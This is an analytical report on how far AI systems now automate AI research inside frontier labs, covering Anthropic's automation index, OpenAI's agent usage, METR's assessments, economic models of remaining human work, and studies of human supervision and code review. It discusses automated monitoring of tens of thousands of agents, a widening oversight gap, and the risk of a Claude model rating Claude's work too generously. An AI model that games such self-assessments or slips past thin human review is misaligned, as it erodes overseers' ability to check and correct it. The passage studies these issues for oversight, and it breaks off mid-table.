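At AL4, the engineer in the first example still sets the goal, but the researcher in the second has little more than a veto. A laboratory could therefore reach AL4 in everything it builds and runs while people still control its research direction. If it reached AL4 in deciding what to research, people would have handed over much of the judgement in which they supposedly outperform AI.

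Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that the list describes how people do research today, and that AI might get results differently. For example, agents that share information in other ways may never need to write a summary memo, so a low rating on that task would not matter.

### OpenAI's agent hours and tokens

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

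An agent's running time measures its effort, but not what it accomplished or who chose the task. In an hour, an agent can do work that would take a person a week, or it can spend the hour on an approach that doesn't work.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by Epoch AI's categories. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities.

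But a share of tokens is a poor measure of who decides, because a decision can be very short. Suppose an agent reads the results of ten experiments and recommends, in 300 tokens, that the team drop nine of them. It then writes 60,000 tokens of code to continue the tenth. Planning makes up only 0.5% of its output, even though it may have determined what the team works on for the next month. If the agent had instead written a 5,000-token strategy that everybody ignored, planning would make up nearly 8% of its output without having affected any decision.

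The measure also leaves out people's decisions, since a choice made in a meeting produces no agent tokens. Agents make some research decisions while coding, such as which cases to leave out of a test, and a program that sorts tokens by type of work would probably count those decisions as building.

Counting decisions is a better approach. In a study of Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This supports the usual account that people plan and AI executes, though Claude still made nearly a third of the planning decisions. The sessions came from Claude Code users in general, not specifically from AI researchers.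 Counting also gives a minor decision, such as choosing a menu item, the same weight as a major one, such as choosing which product to build.

OpenAI's intervention figures are probably its best evidence that people still direct the work. From January to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. However, spotting a flawed experiment and supplying a missing file name may both count as interventions, and only the first shows better judgement than the agent's. The 46% unaided success rate that OpenAI later reported for October is hard to compare with these figures, because it covers shorter tasks and includes failed tasks.

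Agents also seem to be replacing some of the advice colleagues give each other. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments were not working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped the sessions. That kind of troubleshooting belongs to the middle level of Anthropic's ladder of work.

### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled its internal work records from July, including Slack messages, and compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did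 these kinds of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

By Anthropic's own count, people were still making the main decisions in most of its research in August. Claude led 26% of the work, with people only supervising (AL4), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% must have been at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely.

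The result for each phase matters much more than the total when comparing human and AI judgement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* and IT之家 all give a single figure for all AI research and development, which could describe very different situations. If deciding and designing make up 20% of the work, Claude could lead none of that and 32.5% of everything else, for a total of 26%. It could also lead 26% of every phase, which gives the same total but would mean people have lost much more of their supposed lead.

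An earlier Anthropic study of its own staff gives partial evidence about who directs design. Code design and planning had grown from 1% to 10% of the staff's Claude Code use, while implementing new features had grown from 14% to 37%. Engineers were evidently asking Claude for more help with design, but an engineer who asks for a second opinion on a design is still leading it.

The same study suggests that AI's share can rise without people doing any less. Of the Claude Code tasks, 8.6% were small fixes that staff said they would normally have put off. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and Claude leads ten of them. If Claude then takes on 20 extra fixes that nobody would otherwise have made, it leads 30 tasks out of 120, or 25%, up from 10%, while people do the same work as before. This may account for some of the rise in the index.

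The number of agents also limits how closely people can supervise them at AL4. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 cases a week then went to a person. Engineers presumably also check the results they asked for, but nobody can follow that many agents step by step.

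### Companies that grade themselves

A common criticism of such figures is that companies assess their own work. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal of an automated research intern, defined it, measured progress towards it and published the assessment. OpenAI's success rates came from an AI classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended research probably produces many such tasks, so the figures may mostly describe work that is easy to check.

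Anthropic relied even more on its own product, using Claude both to investigate the tasks and to rate them. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A Claude model might rate Claude's work too generously. Even an impartial model could be misled by the records, because an agent leaves a complete log of what it did, while the researcher may have made the decisive suggestion in an unrecorded conversation.

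The headline figure also depends on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. If a stricter rater moved a third of the AL4 work down one level, Claude's share would drop from 26% to about 17%, while the "more than 90%" would stay the same. The rise since February is more reliable than the exact level, because a rater that scored August too generously probably did the same for February. Having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers would help estimate the error.

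A company that has promised stricter safeguards for more capable models has a reason to find that its models are not yet that capable, even though exaggerating their abilities could impress customers and investors. A staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report illustrates this problem. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and the survey was its main evidence about the model's abilities.

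METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. Only 16 people took part. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of under 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as people who put it at 45%. The survey's title named the safety threshold that Anthropic wanted to rule out, and the crucial question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see".

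Five of the 16 participants still did not give the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think the follow-up messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

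METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science after months of public use. The survey's conclusion was probably right, but the survey was a poor way to reach it. The index has a far larger sample and doesn't depend on staff guessing what a model will do in three months, but Anthropic chose the questions and interpreted the answers in both cases. METR's review wasn't fully independent either, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

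METR also argues, much as Anthropic did in June, that AI development could speed up enormously even if people kept control of its overall direction.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

After the two companies released their figures, METR examined Anthropic's data directly and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. As Infobae reports, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI.

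Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

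Anthropic's official statements were more cautious than those of its staff, and apparently too cautious. In its August risk report, the company said it did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not easily have noticed the understatement, because part of the evidence comes from models Anthropic has not released.

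None of this means that Claude now directs the research. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, if the tasks it leads are mostly the less important ones. It also fits what staff told METR about using AI mainly as an assistant.

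METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. It relies on an index of easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepts the redactions make the findings harder to check, but argues publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other companies speed up too. He said in early November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

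## The economics of the tasks left to people

The value of people's work in choosing and designing depends not only on whether they stay ahead of AI, but also on the cost of computing and how much the rest of the work depends on those tasks. A person can therefore earn a good living from a task that AI does better, or lose their livelihood even though AI does their task worse.

### When the worse designer should design

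Suppose that in one day an AI system can produce either 2 architectures or 100 modules (self-contained pieces of a program), while a person can produce either 1 architecture or 2 modules. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up 50 modules for each architecture it produces, while the person gives up only 2. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in design, which means giving up less of other output by doing it.

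If a company needs one architecture a day, it gets far more done by giving the job to the slower designer.

| Who designs | Modules from the AI | Modules from the person | Total modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| The person | 100 | 0 | 100 |

This remains true even if the AI becomes much better at design. It would have to produce 50 architectures a day before it gave up only 2 modules for each one, the same as the person.

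The argument assumes that the company has one AI system and can't get another. If it can rent a second one cheaply, it can have the AI design an architecture for half a day's rent instead of giving up 50 modules. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the general rule that a firm able to hire as many machines and workers as it likes uses a machine for a task when the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a worker. In the example, the person gets the design work only if their daily wage is below half the daily price of the AI.

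The price a person can charge for an architecture depends on how scarce computing is. If modules sell for $20 each and computing is scarce, companies will bid the price of an AI day up to about $2,000, the value of 100 modules. The person can then charge up to $1,000 for an architecture, half the price of an AI day. If new data centres bring the price of an AI day down to $100, the limit falls to $50. The person's comparative advantage hasn't changed, but it guarantees only that they are worth hiring at some wage, and few people would work for that little.

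For some research decisions, the price is already close to the second case. When Jaffe and Sherburn had people and models choose experiments, the best model did better than the experts at about 3% of their cost. People may keep design work for longer, because the example treats all architectures as equally good. A company that will use one design for ten years might pay $1,000 for a slightly better one instead of $50 for an adequate one.

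### The part that does not speed up

Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl formulated in the 1960s to describe computers with several processors, explains why a small amount of slow work can matter so much. Let a job take one unit of time, and let AI do a share p of it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part takes p/s. The whole job is then faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

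If AI does 90% of the work 20 times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the job takes 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 of the original time, so it is about 6.9 times faster overall. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, people's share would still take 0.1 of the original time, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 10 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Limit, however fast AI gets |
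|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

In the 90% case, the human part rises from 10% to 69% of the total time. Doubling the AI's speed would raise the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 8.2, while doubling the people's speed would raise it to 10.5, so a company in this position should probably put additional money into helping its designers.

The law holds only if the job stays the same, but cheap execution can change the job. A team that used to debate for a week which of five designs to build might now build all five and compare them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, the inputs only work in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, some replacement is possible, but the scarce input still limits total output. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of the other.

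Jones and Tonetti put the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. At a value of 0.5, with two equally important tasks, their formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂, where Y is total output and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two tasks' outputs. Amdahl's law has the same form because the times taken by the two parts of a program add up. If a company produces one unit of design and one of code, its output is 0.5. Increasing code to a million units, with design still at one, would raise output to just under 1. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links.

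Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example close to research taste. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he also points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive.

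Weak links can make the remaining human work very valuable. In the 90% example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and competitive pay, the income share of the people doing the last 10% would rise from 10% to 69%. But this holds only if nobody else can move into their job. The programmers whose work AI took over have a strong incentive to do so, and if they can learn to design, they will compete for the same income.

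Jones and Tonetti find that past growth in the economy as a whole came mostly from automating more tasks. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. Their forecasts vary widely with the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

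The historical results are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated and when, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the timing. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti, because it expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

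### Much more code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to look for weak links because a program passes through several stages before it reaches users, and developers leave records at each one. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

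| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. From these figures they estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. If code and human effort had equal weight in the formula for output and the effort stayed the same, even an infinite amount of code would raise output by only 26%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would double output.

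The developers chose when to adopt a tool, and they may have done so just as they started a busy project. To limit this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. As a check, they also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI. These steps make the large rise in coding hard to dismiss, but the cause of the drop between stages is less certain. SlopCodeBench found that AI tends to use more lines than people for the same function, so 17 times as many lines does not mean 17 times as much useful code. A release can also contain more features than before and still count as one.

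Data from four app marketplaces avoid some of these counting problems. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all on one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them, and more of the new apps find almost no audience. We would expect this if developers could build more but had no more ideas that people wanted. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that users need time to discover new apps. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may be where agents help most.

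### When prediction gets cheaper

Cheaper AI can raise the value of one human skill and lower that of another. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this because it treats the human part of a job as a single block. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction, which uses known information to produce missing information, and judgement, which means working out how good or bad each result would be. When a bank sees a suspicious card payment, an AI system can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank still has to decide how bad it would be to insult an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

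*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) sets out a related model of how better prediction changes the value of such knowledge. For example, a company might be considering a new feature that would gain it $100,000 if customers like it and lose it $120,000 if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the company would lose $10,000 on average, so it doesn't build the feature.

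Suppose the feature might have a side effect that only a person with good judgement would notice. If customers like the feature, a hidden benefit would add $150,000, perhaps because the feature opens up a second market, while a hidden cost would subtract $150,000, perhaps because it undermines a product that matters more to the company.

If the company can't predict whether customers will like the feature, noticing the hidden benefit leads it to build, because the average result becomes half of $250,000 minus half of $120,000, or $65,000. Noticing a hidden cost doesn't change the decision, because the company wasn't going to build anyway. If AI can predict whether customers will like the feature, noticing the benefit no longer changes the decision, because the company builds whenever the forecast is good. But somebody who notices the hidden cost can stop it from building a popular feature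 that would lose $50,000.

| What the person notices | Average gain without prediction | Average gain with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden benefit | $65,000 | $0 |
| A hidden cost | $0 | $25,000 |

Better prediction makes people who spot opportunities less valuable and people who spot objections more valuable, contrary to the common advice to become an "ideas person". However, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that cognitive tools that carry out work replace skill at implementation but always increase the value of recognising an opportunity to start or improve something. The two results are compatible because a forecast can lead a company to an opportunity that nobody had recognised, whereas a coding agent is useful only once somebody has thought of something to build. Current AI systems both make predictions and carry out work, so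 the theory alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

In the 2019 paper, the effect also depends on how fast people think. Without a prediction, a quick thinker works out what to do in several possible situations, while a slow one manages one or none. With a prediction, both know which situation to think about. Better prediction and better judgement reinforce each other for the slow thinker but partly replace each other for the quick one, who can prepare for several situations without a prediction.

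People may also hand over decisions that they would make better than the machine. In the 2018 model, a person who oversees more decisions makes each one less well, so it is better to concentrate on the most important ones and leave the rest to the machine. Comparative advantage applies here too, because human attention is scarce.

Both papers assume that only people can exercise judgement, though Agrawal and colleagues ask what happens once AI learns to predict it. A model that could reliably forecast what its users would want after careful thought would turn judgement into another prediction task. TASTE's results suggest that models cannot yet make such forecasts reliably, at least for research proposals.

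### Replacing the workers or the experts

Demirer and colleagues describe other models, by Garicano and by Ide and Talamàs, in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine tasks and more knowledgeable workers handle the exceptions. AI could enter this hierarchy at either level, with opposite effects on the experts.

Suppose a worker meets ten problems a day, solves eight and passes the other two to an expert, who spends half an hour on each. An expert with an eight-hour day can then support eight workers. If AI agents replace the workers and solve 95% of the problems, each agent needs only a quarter of an hour of help a day, so the expert can support 32 of them. Companies would pay more for an expert who can support that many. But if the agents solve only 60% of the problems, the expert can support just four.

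If AI replaces the expert, the workers keep their jobs and ask the AI for help. People with modest knowledge can then do work that used to require a specialist, so specialists can charge much less for what they know. AI is already replacing both workers and experts in software and AI research. Copies of Claude replaced the workers in Sumner's translation of Bun. At OpenAI, agents seem to be replacing the experts, since fewer researchers now go to office hours.

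The calculation also depends on whoever does the routine work knowing when to ask for help, and agents often don't. In ArchEval, when agents without a simulator produced working hardware designs that were worse than the baseline, they had expected most of those designs to be improvements. An expert who can't rely on agents to report exceptions has to check all ten problems, and at ten minutes each could support fewer than five agents.

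### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Unlike most work, AI research produces one of its own inputs, since a better model helps researchers build the next one. This feedback might overcome the drag from weak links. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong it must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

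Their condition follows one extra bit of research effort around the loop:

1. In the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, so that a model of the same ability needs less computing to train. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from the fact that research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
2. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.
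3. The more capable model raises research effort by some further amount. If that amount is more than 1%, each trip around the loop is bigger than the last.

The loop sustains itself if 0.065 points are worth more than 1% of research effort, or about 15% for a full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

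Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the true figure is about a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of those 16 points compounds to about the same fourfold increase. The staff's figure is probably too high, and research as a whole speeds up less than the people in it because the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). On this evidence, the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

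The margin is thin, however. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, well above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. They describe their calculation as very rough, and it is more useful as a guide to what AI companies should measure than as reassurance.

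Even a loop above the threshold could stall. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can reduce only one of them. Progress is fast until that process uses almost no compute, and then the other limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The remaining bottleneck might be human taste, if AI can help with only some parts of research, or a shortage of chips for experiments. They also consider it plausible that AI will accelerate in areas where answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without a similar acceleration elsewhere.

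### How much progress depends on rare ideas

Anthropic thinks a shortage of human ideas would slow AI research only a little, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart and agents can do much of the incremental work between them. The company estimates that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, people who spend nearly all their time choosing directions could each steer far more research than before.

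Amdahl's law supports part of this argument. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time, speeding up all their other work can make research at most 20 times faster. At 9%, the limit is about 11 times. At the roughly doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October, the hours people spend choosing directions are unlikely to be the main constraint.

But hours are a poor measure of importance. A team may choose its direction in an afternoon and lose a year if the choice was wrong. Faster execution reduces the time lost to mistakes, so a team that can test a direction in a week can be wrong more often. This supports Anthropic's view, but it applies less when a test needs thousands of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on the final training of its models. Even if agents write code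 quickly and run experiments continuously, the chips still cost money, so choosing experiments well reduces spending.

Incremental work may also run out of things to improve. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed, and after that they need a different idea. Cunningham and colleagues count such diminishing returns among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. They suggest agents might raise benchmark scores while remaining poor at major breakthroughs, such as a method that lets models learn efficiently in new environments, though they say an agent might come across such a method while trying to raise a score. The incremental steps since the Transformer all built on it, so nobody can tell from those years how far such steps would have gone without it.

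## What human supervisors do, and how well

If agents take over most of the incremental work while people choose its direction, programmers and researchers will spend much of their day supervising. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and review Claude's instead once it is as good as theirs. It warns that review will then slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Human judgement is useful in that job only if people can apply it to work they didn't do themselves.

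### The supervisor's job, step by step

A supervisor sets a goal, supplies context, defines the limits of the design, steps in when something goes wrong, and accepts or rejects the result. The table shows what this could involve when an agent adds refunds to the payment service described earlier.

| Step | Example | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Decide that refunds are worth building before vouchers | Judgement about what matters |
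| Supply context | Mention that finance staff correct wrong payments every evening | Knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Fix the design limits | Allow only one part of the code to change balances | Architectural judgement |
| Step in | Stop the agent when it starts writing a second way to change balances | Attention, and a memory of the design |
| Accept or reject | Check the refund code and decide whether to release it | Careful reading, and some judgement |

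The claim that people still outperform AI applies mainly to setting the goal and the design limits. People are better at supplying context because they have access to information the AI lacks, not because their judgement is better.

Supervisors who accept or reject work do two different jobs. One is reading the work to check details, such as whether code for issuing refunds handles a second currency. A model can do this faster and perhaps better. The other is making decisions, such as whether to release that code with a known fault before the Christmas season, which requires a sense of what a delay would cost. A supervisor who spends all day on the reading uses little of the judgement in which people supposedly outperform AI.

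Supervisors need to read the work in order to judge it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Someone who approves changes without understanding them has control, but it isn't informed. The paper uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by keeping detailed logs and helping with the checks.

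### When people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users can turn on auto-approve to let it continue without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

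Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Its explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and watch for trouble.

This is plausible, and it may be a sensible way to supervise, since a person who has just approved 50 harmless commands will probably not read the next one carefully. But the figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, on which people interrupt more often anyway. And users who found the agent hard to control may have given up before their 750th session, leaving a group that trusted it more from the start. Anthropic would have to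 count how many harmful actions users stopped and how many they missed to measure their skill at stepping in.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude partly indicate which skills they used. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. The largest category combines facts Claude lacked with mistakes the user spotted, so it doesn't show how much judgement people contributed. OpenAI's intervention rate has the same weakness.

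Claude's own stops are easier to interpret. In 35% of them it offered the user a choice between approaches, which is close to asking for a design decision. In 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

That is encouraging, but an agent can ask for help only when it notices a problem, and the agents in ArchEval often didn't. Anthropic says Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself classified the stops and interruptions, and the data end in early 2026, several model generations ago.

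People seem to supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. Among customers who build their own software on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code. On highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, the share was 67%. Complex tasks have more steps, and approving each step takes too long, so people have to rely more on checking the finished work.

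### More changes than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how AI agents affect human review. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests approved and merged per engineer.

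The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. By comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He et al. estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level and that the rest was due to trends across the company. The company also put no limit on spending on AI tools, so most other companies should expect a smaller increase.

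Because the number of active developers also grew, the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table uses the shares reported by He and colleagues and applies them to 100 pull requests before the target and the corresponding 310 after it.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
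| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed careful reading or a glance at the title.

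He et al. found that the load per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and used to review ten changes. She now has 20, so her time for each falls from an hour to 30 minutes. If her changes are typical in length, her time per line falls from about 100 seconds to 30, and reading everything at the old pace would take her 35 hours a week.

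She could read everything quickly, or leave some changes to an AI reviewer. If she gives 16 routine changes 15 minutes each, she has six hours left for the other four, or 90 minutes each, which is more than she used to spend on any change. But she has to identify those four before reading them, for example by checking which changes touch customers' balances. This is selection again, and a good architecture makes it easier by keeping the code that can do the most damage in one place.

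Despite the thinner review, the usual warning signs hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

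AI reviewers may have found the faults that people stopped looking for, or many human reviews may never have found much. There may also be damage that these measures miss, such as decaying structure or faults that nobody has noticed yet. Merge rates are a poor measure of quality once approval has become easier to get. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and their data don't support a stronger claim.

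AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. In public projects, however, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster on average than people's. The paper suggests that agents there may get smaller and better-defined tasks. Fast merging isn't always a sign of good work. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

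The company's experience may not be typical, because its staff had a target to meet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This difference disappeared once the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

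Review was much rarer for what the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their review rate fell below 30%. Among projects that stayed active throughout, it was about 40%, compared with roughly 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before they had agents. These contributors already received less review than others, and agents seem to have widened the gap.

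### What an AI reviewer catches

Companies can use AI to review code as well as write it. At Anthropic, Claude now checks every proposed change to the company's software for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic found in a retrospective test that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai.

Those bugs had all got past the company's engineers and its other checks, so finding a third of them is a good result. Suppose people catch 80 of every 100 bugs. If Claude then catches a third of the other 20, about 13 remain. But a company can't infer from this what would happen if it dropped its human reviewers, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 80 Claude would have caught. Anthropic also doesn't report how often Claude raises false alarms, which take up the time that automatic review is supposed to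 save.

The result also may not apply to code that Claude wrote. People introduced some of the bugs behind past incidents, and their mistakes may differ from Claude's. Sumner's reviewing agents on Bun caught many faults in other copies' work, so separate copies can help, but a person or a different company's model may notice faults that those copies miss.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

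*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. This is relevant to supervision because a company that has a person check an AI's decisions presumably expects the two together to do better than the AI alone.

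When people were better than AI on their own, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people identified birds in photographs and detected fake hotel reviews, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

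| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
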